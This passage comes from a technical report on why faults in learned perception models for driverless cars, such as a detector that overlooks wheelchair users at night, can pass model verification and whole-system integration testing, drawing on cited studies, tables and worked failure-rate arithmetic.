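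The result with blank cameras is stronger evidence than the result with halved speed, because any planner should plan a shorter path for a slower car. Blanking the cameras also raised the share of planned paths that crossed the edge of the road from 2.47 to 3.71 percent, a change that the average distance hardly reflects. Current motion is a good cue for planning a path, except when the road bends or somebody steps into it.

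If developers anticipate a misleading correlation, they can collect data in which it does not hold. The National Academies committee says that finding practical ways to prevent, or at least detect, unanticipated ones is an open research problem.

### Equal scores, different models

A dataset often doesn't determine which fault a model will have. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which model the developers get depends on incidental choices, such as the random seed (the number that determines the network's starting parameters).

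D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so the 50 networks were interchangeable by that measure. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, accuracy averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated images.

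They found the same in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random seed used for the last phase of training, yet their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) takes the idea further by deliberately training sets of models that agree on familiar data and diverge elsewhere. It concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent. It also warns that a model may do well on unfamiliar data by accident, because of hidden assumptions that can fail later.

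*Planning for Mistakes* seems to contradict this by claiming that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. Alcorn and colleagues have strong evidence for that claim, since ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4 percent of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified. The two findings could both hold if the outcome depends on the data. When a shortcut works throughout the data, or a condition is missing entirely, retrained models are likely to share the fault. When the data support several ways of solving the task equally well, chance determines which faults a model has. A team that runs two networks as a safeguard therefore cannot assume that they will fail together or that they will fail independently.

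### Why the fault is hard to see

A programmer could find the heating controller's fault by reading its code. A neural network's code describes only how to multiply and add. Its behaviour comes from millions of parameters acting together, and a missing condition leaves no gap among them. Kuwajima and colleagues point out that engineers can record every activation in a network and still not understand what the activations mean.

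Some tools mark the regions of an image that led to an output, or trace the output back to influential training examples. The National Academies committee likens them to debuggers for data and notes that they take a lot of labour. They also need an input to explain, so a team that has no picture of a wheelchair user at night cannot use them to examine that case.

Once trained, most models are deterministic, so the same image produces the same mistake every time. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a hypothetical obstacle detector for a driverless train that is right 99.99 percent of the time but consistently fails to recognise wheelchair users. Treating the remaining 0.01 percent as bad luck spread evenly over all passengers would be a serious error.

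A model may be less confident in such cases, but it can still give a wrong answer with high confidence. A classifier typically divides 100 percent among the classes it knows, and it has no separate output for "unlike anything in training". In Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers with a confidence of 70 percent or more occurred throughout the range of poses. Overall, though, the network was less confident when it was wrong (typically 21 percent) than when it was right (41 percent). This agrees with the drift towards a blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe, because a blind guess among many equally common classes has low confidence.

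A network's confidence tends to fall with distance from its training data, but individual inputs can still get a high score, especially if they resemble something familiar. The common statement that networks are overconfident away from their training data is therefore too sweeping. If one class dominates the labels, even a guess made without information from the input is confident. Developers also cannot assume that the results of checking confidence on familiar data will hold for unfamiliar data. The relation between confidence and accuracy was nearly identical in two of D'Amour and colleagues' retinal models for all four camera types in the training data, but differed markedly between them for a fifth type that was absent from it.

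### When a gap does no damage

Many gaps in a dataset never become faults, because the model generalises across them. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, studied when this happens. One of their datasets has 15,000 rendered images of five car models, each shown from five ranges of angle, giving 25 combinations of car and viewpoint. They withheld some combinations from training and varied how many of the others they trained the network on, while keeping the total number of images the same. Training on more combinations made the network better at recognising the withheld ones, but slightly worse at recognising the familiar ones.

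Some units in the successful networks responded to a particular car from any angle, and others responded to a particular angle whatever the car. A detector might similarly identify wheelchair users at night if its training images include wheelchair users by day and many other people at night. A team facing the 1,728 combinations of conditions in the road-sign example may therefore not need images of all of them. However, the experiment used five cars in rendered scenes, and it provides no rule for deciding which combinations a team can safely leave out.

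Results in real weather are mixed. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a detector that worked reliably in clear daylight still found large vehicles in fog, but it found fewer objects in rain and was least stable at night. A detector can also fail in conditions that are well represented in its training data. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) describes one that often missed a vehicle at night even though nearly half its training data were night scenes. Only the vehicle's own lights were on, and the night images were the blurriest, possibly because of longer exposures. More night driving data would help if the training set had few vehicles lit like that one, but not if the images simply contained too little information.

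Developers now often start with a large model pretrained on a huge general collection of images and adapt it with their own data, which fills many gaps. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reports that very large networks, trained on between 300 million and 3.6 billion images, were quite robust to the kind of poses on which Inception-v3 had failed. Ollikka (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that people did very well on deliberately challenging images, while leading vision networks and general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were "systematically brittle", with the exception of Gemini 1.5. One family of networks, SWAG, was robust in the earlier study and brittle in the later one, so measured robustness depends a good deal on how hard the test is. Newer models have since replaced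 the general ones in that comparison, and Gemini's result suggests that the weakness is not inherent in the approach.

Even after pretraining, chance affects which of many equally good models developers get. D'Amour and colleagues took a network pretrained on 300 million images and fine-tuned it 30 times with different random seeds. The resulting models averaged 55.5 percent accuracy on the pixelated images, compared with 19.7 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50. But the standard deviation of their accuracy was still 1.9 percentage points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on the standard test.

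Pretraining also means that a safety team can no longer tell from its own dataset whether to expect a model to handle the cases that dataset lacks. The team can list what is missing from its driving recordings, such as wheelchair users at night, but the model may have learned to handle those cases well from the general pretraining data. The team usually did not assemble that data and may have no practical way to search it for them.

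## Why model verification misses the fault

Model verification is the last check on a trained model before engineers build it into a larger system. They usually run the model on labelled examples that were not in its training data and count its mistakes. According to the University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, the evidence from verification should give sufficient confidence that the model will satisfy its safety requirements throughout operation. A detector that overlooks wheelchair users at night can pass such a test even if the engineers run it correctly.

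### What the test measures

Burton writes the safety requirement as a guarantee, G, which the output must meet for every input that satisfies a set of assumptions, A. For a pedestrian detector, A might be that the car is in a town and its camera is clean. G might be that the detector finds every pedestrian within a critical distance at least once in any N successive images. No team can check every possible input, so Burton accepts a system that meets the guarantee often enough:

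P(A and G) ÷ P(A) ≥ AC

P(A) is the probability that an input in operation satisfies the assumptions. P(A and G) is the probability that an input in operation satisfies the assumptions and the system meets the guarantee on it. AC is the acceptance criterion, for example 0.999. Burton applies the formula to the model together with its post-processing, but engineers can use the same form for the model alone.

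Nobody knows these probabilities for a system as complex as a self-driving car. Engineers instead count failures in a test set, which gives Burton's measured failure rate:

λ = (test inputs that satisfy A but fail G) ÷ (test inputs that satisfy A)

They accept the system if 1 − λ is greater than AC. This formula gives every test input the same weight, whereas the acceptance condition weights each input by how often it occurs. The two agree only if each kind of input is as common in the test set as it will be in operation.

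For example, a detector might fail on 1 percent of daytime images and 10 percent of night images. If 5 percent of the test images were taken at night, the measured failure rate is 1.45 percent. If a car using the detector does 20 percent of its driving at night, the failure rate on the road is 2.8 percent, nearly twice as high. The mix of test images affects the measured rate because a gap in the training data concentrates failures on particular kinds of input.

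Neither formula counts inputs outside the assumptions in A. If daylight is one of those assumptions, a detector that fails every day at dusk can still meet its acceptance criterion. The danger depends on whether anything stops the car from driving at dusk.

### Test data from the same source

Teams commonly record and label one body of data, then divide it into training and test sets. The York guidance requires these sets to be disjoint, but they can still be similar in many ways.

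The makers of the nuScenes driving dataset split their recordings into training and test sets by time. This keeps the same vehicle from appearing in the same position in both sets, so the split is fair for testing a detector of moving objects. But the recordings cover only about five square kilometres, and the cars drove the same streets many times. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that 85.5 percent of the test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. For Argoverse 2, which covers a larger area, the figure was 41.9 percent. A model that maps the road from camera images can therefore score well by memorizing the street. In the same study, separating the test streets from the training streets lowered some models' mean average precision by more than 45 points on a 100-point scale.

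Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found the same problem in NAVSIMv1, a benchmark for models that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. In this benchmark, 89.6 percent of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each of four planners twice, once on the original training set and once on a set from areas separate from the test areas. They then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on, although the version trained on the original set may have seen other drives through the same places.

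| Planner | Score, original training | Score, separate areas | Complete failures, original | Complete failures, separate areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

The score fell by only a few points, but the share of scenes in which the planner failed completely roughly doubled for DiffusionDrive and DrivoR. The different mix of cities in the two training sets cannot explain much of the drop in score, because the planner without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere.

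Researchers disagree about whether planners memorise places. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in DrivoR's score on a benchmark that includes re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues, who discuss that work, repeated the removal with DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes, and both planners lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. The two groups used different planners and kinds of scene, so the disagreement remains open for re-rendered scenes, but verification usually uses recorded drives.

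Some overlap between training and test images is easy to detect. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a method that computes a short code from each image's appearance and compares the codes to flag training and test images that look alike. It should find near-duplicates, but it is likely to miss the same junction filmed from the opposite direction.

Using different streets for training and testing does not help with conditions that the team never recorded. If the team never recorded a wheelchair user at night, no split of the recordings will put one in the test set. The measured failure rate then does not cover the inputs where the training data are weakest. The assumptions behind the data collection also carry over to testing, since a team that did not list e-scooters when it planned its training data has no reason to list them when it plans its tests.

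Testing on data that somebody else collected can expose such faults. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020), Hasan, Liao and colleagues trained pedestrian detectors on CityPersons, which comes from 27 cities in and around Germany, and tested them on Caltech, which comes from Los Angeles. Four detectors designed for pedestrians made more than twice the error of versions trained on Caltech. A general-purpose object detector did about as well with either training set. Hasan and colleagues attribute the difference to specialised designs that researchers had tuned to particular benchmarks. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) reports poor transfer even between CityPersons and a second European dataset with a similar camera position, resolution and region.

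These four detectors are several generations old, and different cameras or labelling rules may explain part of any such drop. But each had performed well on its own test set.

Safety guidance also asks for independence between the people who develop a model and those who verify it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the 2021 edition of the York method, requires teams to keep verification data from developers, who might otherwise tailor the model to particular samples. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, propose a "certification set" for aircraft software that a separate team holds and developers never see. This prevents developers from tuning the model to the test, but Durand and colleagues also want the training, validation and test sets to come from the same distribution,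 so a condition missing from the shared source will be missing from all three.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Verification assumes that the test labels are correct. If the same annotators labelled the training and test sets using the same instructions, the model may have learned their labelling habits, and the test will score predictions that follow those habits as correct.

Annotators might overlook 60 distant cars in a test set of 1,000 cars. A detector trained on similar labels might then miss those 60 and 10 others. Its true miss rate is 7 percent, but the measured rate is 1.1 percent because the test counts only the 10 misses among the 940 labelled cars. A better detector that also finds the 60 distant cars gets the same measured miss rate, but the test counts those 60 detections as false alarms, so engineers who choose by test score will choose the worse detector.

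Scattered labelling mistakes instead make an accurate model's error rate look higher than it is. Suppose 1 percent of the labels in a two-class test are wrong at random. A model with a true error rate of 0.1 percent will appear to have a rate of about 1.1 percent, and a model with twice as many errors will appear to have a rate of about 1.2 percent. The labels are too inaccurate to distinguish the two models, let alone to verify a required error rate of 0.1 percent.

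Correcting labels by hand is slow. For *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from the errors that several vision models made on public validation images, including 3,769 from KITTI. Annotators spent 1,500 person-hours matching the errors to known kinds of failure and correcting the outlines of the objects. Reviewing only the disagreements between model and label is faster, but it will not find the 60 distant cars, because the model and the labels agree on them.

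### What an average conceals

Even a representative and perfectly labelled test set can conceal a serious fault if the engineers report only one figure. Let a model fail on 40 percent of the cases in a slice that makes up 0.5 percent of operation, and on 2 percent of everything else. Its total error rate is

0.005 × 40% + 0.995 × 2% = 2.19%

The weak slice raises the model's overall error rate from 2 percent to 2.19 percent. In a test of 10,000 images, chance alone can move the measured rate by about 0.29 percentage points either way (a 95 percent margin), so an engineer who expected 2 percent would have no reason to investigate 2.19 percent. Reading through the failures might help, but only about 20 of the 219 would come from the slice.

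The fault becomes obvious once engineers test the slice separately. It contains about 50 images, and 20 failures in 50 cannot plausibly come from a model with a 2 percent error rate. Slice testing therefore needs little data if the engineers know which slice to separate and have labels that identify it. *Safety*, a chapter of the same textbook as *Planning for Mistakes*, recommends assembling such slices for unusual cases that barely affect overall accuracy.

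An average miss rate can also hide how failures are distributed over time. If 100 pedestrians each appear in 20 frames, a detector that misses each pedestrian in one frame has a miss rate of 5 percent. A detector that finds 95 pedestrians in every frame but never finds the other five has the same rate, and those five are the ones in danger. Burton points out that post-processing may filter out scattered errors, while consecutive errors are harder to detect.

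### What a test without failures shows

A random test set includes rare conditions only by chance. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 images, the chance that a random test set of 10,000 contains none is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. Even when the condition appears, it will probably appear only once or twice. A model that fails on 40 percent of such images has about a 67 percent chance of completing the test without failing on any of them.

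A model can pass every trial in a test and still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails with probability p, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 independent trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. One failure in the same test raises the bound to about 4.7/n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per trial, they would need about three billion trials without a failure.

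The trials must also be independent, which frames of driving data rarely are. Consecutive frames show the same people in the same light. If 10,000 frames come from 100 clips, and the model tends to succeed or fail on a whole clip, the test is closer to 100 trials than to 10,000, and the bound is closer to 3 percent than to 0.03 percent. Poh and colleagues allow for this by computing their margins of error from whole drives instead of single scenes. Driving datasets also repeat locations. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* reports that Argoverse 2 has nearly four times as many samples as nuScenes but occupies only 1.7 times as many 60-metre map squares.

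Repeated testing on the same data weakens the result further. If the team retrains and retests a model each time it fails, it will eventually select one that happens to pass. The 3/n bound does not apply once the team has used the test set to choose the model.

Durand and colleagues recommend deliberately adding rare cases to the test set and weighting each case by its likelihood in operation. Suppose a team adds 1,000 images of the 1-in-10,000 condition to 10,000 ordinary images, and the model fails on 400 of the added images and 200 of the ordinary ones. The raw failure rate is 5.5 percent, which greatly exaggerates how often the model will fail in use. Weighting corrects the rate to 2.00 percent, but the 40 percent failure rate on the rare condition then barely affects the total. The team therefore needs a separate limit on the failure rate for that condition, as well as one on the weighted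 total.

### Searching for weak slices

Engineers can test only the slices of data they think of, and slice discovery algorithms are meant to find the others. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a subset of the data whose average loss exceeds the overall average by some margin and whose members are similar enough that a person can interpret the subset. The algorithm needs labelled data from outside the training set, because a deep network fits its training data almost perfectly and leaves few errors there to group.

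Many of these algorithms represent each image as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and then look for clusters with many errors. A person inspects each cluster and tries to say what its images have in common, for example "stop signs in snow".

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can correctly identify a model's weaknesses. They showed 15 participants 40 slices produced by two leading algorithms (Domino and PlaneSpot), along with random samples of misclassified images. The participants wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought an object detector was weak. The researchers then gathered new images matching each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them. Participants were more likely to be right when they used the algorithms' slices than when they used random errors, but they were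 still sometimes wrong, and different people often described the same slice differently.

Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between the number of images in a slice that fitted a description and whether the description was correct. A slice may consist mostly of missed stop signs in snow even though the detector finds nearly all the other snowy signs, because the algorithm selected the images partly for being errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) concludes that a discovered slice is a source of hypotheses, which engineers must then check on all the examples of the condition.

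Newer methods add such checks. In GH-ESD, developed at Apple, a language model lists conditions that might cause failures, such as "bicycle at night", and a second model proposes more from descriptions of the images. A third step scores how well each object fits each condition and tests whether errors become more likely as the fit improves. Zhang and colleagues compared GH-ESD with other methods on their benchmark, which contains 21 known weak slices for object detection. For each known slice, they took the discovered slice that matched it best and measured what fraction of its ten most typical members belonged to the known slice. On this measure, called precision at 10, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and the best competitor scored 0.63.

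This comparison shows how well the methods recover weaknesses that experts had already recognised. To score the methods cleanly, Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answer everywhere outside the known slices, so the benchmark contains no unknown weaknesses. *Domino* (2022) similarly relies on planted weaknesses. *HiBug2* (2025) observes that in real use nobody has a true list of a model's weak slices. It also reports that repairing one slice improved accuracy on others that shared a feature with it, so the number of slices is a poor guide to the number of faults.

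No method of this kind can find a slice that has no images in it. A language model may well produce a useful suggestion, such as "wheelchair user at night", but no one can verify it unless the test data contains such images.

### Test data built around suspected defects

Software testers sometimes begin with a list of typical defects, such as division by zero, and write tests that would reveal each one. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adapts this idea to learned models. A team chooses a measure of data quality, adds test data until the measure reaches its target, and checks whether the model does worse on the added data. If it does, the added data has probably revealed a weakness. The team then repeats the process with another measure.

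Sahu and Carlan tried this on two small systems. One was built to recognise stop signs, and it missed 3.33 percent of the stop signs in a set of German road-sign photographs. The test data included no snowy conditions, so they added artificial snow to the images, and the miss rate rose to 32.6 percent.

The other system marked the pixels that belong to railway tracks and other parts of a scene. Its score, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct areas, was 57.68 percent on 1,000 test images. Those images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, so by that measure they were almost complete. But the weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, and none of the images showed fog. With artificial fog, the score fell to 43.87 percent.

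The study's 99.71 percent coverage figure counts only combinations of labels on a list, so a condition missing from the list cannot lower it. The measure also counts a combination as covered if it appears in a single image, but one image cannot show that the model handles that combination.

Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that they used artificial changes because they lacked the resources to collect new images. Their results do not show how the models would perform in real snow or fog. A drop in performance also does not prove that the test data is good, because an image with so much artificial snow that no person could see the sign would lower the score too. A team needs to confirm that the added images resemble conditions in which the system has to work. Even so, the method used few resources to reveal measurable weaknesses from two omissions that ordinary testing had missed.

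### Coverage inside the network

Testers of conventional software measure how much of a program their tests execute. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks by measuring which neurons, or patterns of neurons, the test inputs activate. Tools such as DeepXplore use it to find unusual inputs.

The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak. If a line of code never runs during testing, the tests cannot reveal its bugs. A neural network has no separate neuron for each situation, so ordinary street scenes may activate every neuron even if none of them includes a wheelchair user. The 2021 AMLAS guidance says that neuron coverage is not strictly analogous to traditional coverage, although it can help identify corner cases. Burton warns that measurements of a network's internals may not correspond to anything that leads to errors, and regards them as support for other evidence.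 Durand and colleagues reject methods that require access to a network's internals because architectures differ too much and change too quickly.

Sahu and Carlan also altered road-sign images to produce patterns of neuron activity that were missing from their test set. The model missed 98.33 percent of the stop signs in the altered images. The procedure does not guarantee that a camera would ever record anything like these images, and without evidence that one would, the figure is of little use for judging safety on the road.

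### Proofs of robustness

Mathematical proof seems to avoid the trouble with samples, since it covers every input in a region, including those nobody has tested. The property that engineers most often try to prove is local robustness. For a model f, a known input x and a maximum distance ε, it requires that

if d(x, x′) < ε, then f(x) = f(x′)

for every input x′. In other words, no change smaller than ε alters the answer. The distance d may be the largest change in any pixel. *Safety* emphasises that the property belongs to one input and its surroundings. No useful model can have it everywhere, because somewhere there must be a boundary between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and inputs close to it will change sides.

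Network size is one obstacle to formal verification. Sahu and Carlan say formal methods can handle networks of up to a few thousand neurons, whereas safety-critical perception uses millions of neurons and parameters. Durand and colleagues, writing about aircraft, also describe formal verifiers as slow and limited to small, simple architectures.

The second obstacle is that even a completed proof may reveal little about real conditions, and faster computers would not remove it. The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a proof that no pixel change below 0.06 alters the output for one image, and notes that this reveals little about rain. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.06 is about 15 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. A raindrop on the lens can change a patch of pixels by far more, and a slight shift of the camera changes pixels along every edge in the picture. Researchers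 have developed proofs for changes in brightness or scale, but according to Durand and colleagues these require a modified training process or a full model of how the camera forms its image.

A model can be locally robust and still wrong, because local robustness only means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. If a detector classifies a wheelchair user at night as background, a proof may show that it will keep doing so under every small change to the image. Engineers would notice the mistake if they had that image and its correct label, but then an ordinary test would have been enough to find it.

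Proofs are more informative when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, takes quantities such as the distance and speed of another aircraft and advises which way to turn. Researchers verified a neural-network version by proving that it gives no inconsistent advice across whole regions of situations. They could do this because an engineer can define such a region by setting limits on distance, angle and speed. But nobody can set limits on pixel values that include all images of wheelchair users and no others.

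## Why system integration testing misses the fault

In system integration testing, engineers run the learned component as part of the whole car, in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads. They judge how the car behaves, such as whether it stops for a pedestrian. A detector that overlooks wheelchair users at night can pass these tests too, because other parts of the system correct or hide many of its mistakes.

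*A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues, 2019) describes the common design as a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, planning chooses a path, and a motion controller steers and brakes. Perception usually has several steps. A detector finds objects in each frame, a tracker links them across frames, and a fusion step combines the results from different sensors. A prediction step then estimates where each road user will go.

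### From a missed detection to the brakes

Many trackers keep tracking an object for a short time after the detector loses it. Suppose a tracker drops an object after five misses in a row, and the detector misses a pedestrian in 20 percent of frames at random. The chance that five given frames are all misses is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent, so the tracker compensates for nearly all of these errors. But it can't compensate when the detector never finds a pedestrian, because there is no track to continue.

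A tracker can also make an error worse. It may wait for three detections in a row before it reports a new object, to suppress false alarms. At ten frames a second, a detector that detects a pedestrian in 90 percent of frames takes 0.37 seconds on average to produce three in a row. If it detects the pedestrian in only 40 percent of frames, it takes 2.4 seconds on average, and a car at 50 km/h covers 34 metres in that time.

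Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured such effects in a simulator. They removed the perception software from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and gave its planner a list of objects with artificial errors. They ran each experiment at least 30 times. In one group of tests, the car followed a slower vehicle to a red light while the error model hid that vehicle at random. Fewer runs ended in a collision when the vehicle was visible in more frames, but only up to about 75 percent of frames. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if each gap was short.

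The result was different for a pedestrian walking across the road. The error model now reported her in every frame, but sometimes as a new object, so the software lost her history. When this happened in about half the frames, a track lasted two frames on average. The software could not estimate her speed, did not predict that she would enter the car's path, and did not brake. Losing the history did little harm when the obstacle was already in the lane, because the car had to brake regardless of where the obstacle was heading. Piazzoni and colleagues designed the pedestrian test to reproduce the failures behind a fatal crash in 2018.

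In another test, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road. The car failed even with perfect perception, so the planner was at fault. An integration test therefore doesn't show which module caused a failure, or rule out a faulty module when the car passes.

The motion controller is the last stage and corrects deviations from the planned path. It can smooth out a plan that jitters from frame to frame, but it will also accurately follow a plan that would hit an undetected pedestrian.

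### Faults behind redundant sensors

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, repeated the approach with errors learned from data. They ran Apollo's perception software on recordings from the nuScenes driving dataset, compared its output with the labels, and built three error models: one for a front camera, one for lidar, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. They ran three scenarios 500 times with each model. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or the other vehicle. They consider coming that close as serious as a collision.

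| Sensors | Pedestrian crosses | Slow car ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An engineer who tested only the full set of sensors would see 1,500 runs without a dangerous approach and have no reason to suspect the camera. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, but placed her so inaccurately that the planner did not predict a collision. Position errors had hardly affected safety in the 2020 experiments, probably because those errors were only random noise around the true position, with a standard deviation of at most 12 percent of the distance. The 99.2 percent is not an estimate for cars on sale, because the simulated vehicle was a hypothetical combination of Apollo's software and the nuScenes sensors.

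Redundancy works best when the sensors fail in different circumstances. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) examines what happens when they don't. A causal Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. In the paper's example, small or hidden objects weaken sensor 1, and dense traffic and distance weaken sensor 2. Dense traffic also hides more objects from sensor 1. A conventional fault tree cannot express this link because it treats its basic causes as independent.

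The fused output loses an object in one case in 10,000 when only one sensor misses it, and in 95 percent of cases when both do. The probabilities in the paper imply the following numbers of misses per 10,000 objects.

| Conditions | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Fused output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden, light traffic | 80 | 30 | 0.24 |
| Objects largely hidden, dense traffic | 319 | 248 | 7.6 |

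In the easy conditions, testers who record only the fused output would see one miss in about 42,000 objects, although sensor 1 alone would have missed about 340 of them. In the hard conditions, sensor 1's miss rate is four times as high and sensor 2's about eight times as high, but the fused miss rate is 32 times as high because the two increases multiply. Gansch and colleagues chose these probabilities for illustration rather than measuring them on a real system. Their model also leaves out training gaps that both sensors share, such as labelled drives that include no wheelchair users at night.

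Engineers who rely on test logs can also choose the wrong remedy. In a smaller example from the same paper, a camera detector does better in strong light, mainly because strong light tends to come with sunny weather. If engineers follow the correlation and brighten every image, the share of missed objects rises from 5.5 to 5.66 percent. If they instead follow the causal analysis and shift the images towards medium brightness, it falls to 5.39 percent.

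### Errors that leave the plan unchanged

A planner often chooses the right action for a reason unrelated to the object that the detector missed. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, describe a simple class of braking controllers for which this is easy to see. Each object o in the scene S has a demand d(o), which measures how strongly the car must brake for it, and the largest demand decides the action:

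action(S) = q(max d(o))

The function q turns the demand into one of a few levels, such as keep speed, decelerate or brake hard. Missing an object changes the action only if every detected object requires a lower level. If a car fails to detect a wheelchair user crossing in front of it but is already braking hard for a queue at a red light, it still stops and passes the test. Something similar may explain the last column of the camera results above. The share of dangerous runs fell from 99.2 to 59.0 percent when there was a slow car ahead as well as a pedestrian, which Piazzoni and colleagues attribute to slower driving when there are two obstacles.

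*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) provides terms for the distinction by splitting a perception error into a planning-invariant part, which leaves the planner's comparison of its options unchanged, and a planning-critical part, which alters it. The usual detection scores ignore this difference. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they treat all errors equally, whether an error causes needless sudden braking, an emergency stop or no reaction at all.

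Researchers have therefore proposed scores that weight each error by its effect on the planner. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) scores a set of detections by how it influences a planner. People without special training agreed with this score significantly more often than with standard detection scores. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) weights errors about each road user by how sensitive the car's plan is to that road user.

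Such weights help engineers decide which known errors to fix first, but they can hide a latent fault. If the detector misses a dozen wheelchair users on pavements, the plan stays the same each time, so the errors get almost no weight. The same fault would get a high weight only in a recording where a wheelchair user rolled into the road. The weights also depend on the planner. Piazzoni and colleagues note that one planner may cope well with false alarms and badly with misclassified objects, while another does the opposite, so no score carries over to every planner.

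Pham and colleagues insert an imaginary object at many positions around the car and check whether the car's action would change, so they don't need a recording of a dangerous situation. They then run a high-resolution detector only at the positions where the action would change and on the detections that the current action depends on. On three driving datasets, this produced the same action as full high-resolution perception in 97.5 to 98.7 percent of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. However, the method aims to match the high-resolution detector's action, which may not be the correct one. If that detector also overlooks wheelchair users, the method will reproduce its mistake. For testing, the imaginary objects may be more useful than the saved computation, because engineers can use them to find where missing a person would change the car's action.

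Another approach is to search for harmful errors. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) found sets of perception errors that score well on common detection metrics and still make the car break driving rules. In *EMPERROR* (2024), Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues did a similar search on real scenes from nuScenes. They trained a network to imitate the errors of three camera-based detectors, including false alarms and errors that affect groups of objects. Then they adjusted the imitated errors to steer a learned planner's path close to other road users, while keeping every adjustment within three standard deviations of what was typical for the network. The table gives the share of scenes in which the path planned for the next three seconds hit something.

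| Detector | Real detections | Typical imitated errors | Worst plausible errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 6.28% |

Hanselmann and colleagues compared the harmful errors with the detector's ordinary ones for DETR3D and found that the harmful errors were about as large or smaller. They were harmful because of where they fell. Many led to plans with sudden braking or acceleration, including in stationary traffic. The search for harmful errors failed in about 94 percent of scenes, which is consistent with most errors being harmless. These results don't predict collisions on a road, because the planner was a simple prototype and the test was open-loop, meaning that the car never carried out its plan and so couldn't correct it a moment later.

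### Simulators that leave out the fault

Much simulation bypasses the detector. According to Hanselmann and colleagues, most work on learned planners gives the planner the true positions of all objects. In such a test, the planner receives the position of a wheelchair user at night, so it brakes and the test passes, even though the detector would have missed that person.

Some simulators instead generate artificial camera images and laser scans and run the real perception software on them. Piazzoni and colleagues consider this promising but computationally demanding, because the simulator has to produce every image at the camera's full resolution and frame rate, and they think sensor physics is still too hard to reproduce. They cite work by Talwar and colleagues in which detectors trained on synthetic images performed poorly on real ones, and vice versa. A rendered image can hide a fault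 if it lacks the noise and motion blur that make a real person hard to detect in the dark. Rendering can also cause errors that no real camera would, and engineers who dismiss these as artefacts may also dismiss a real error.

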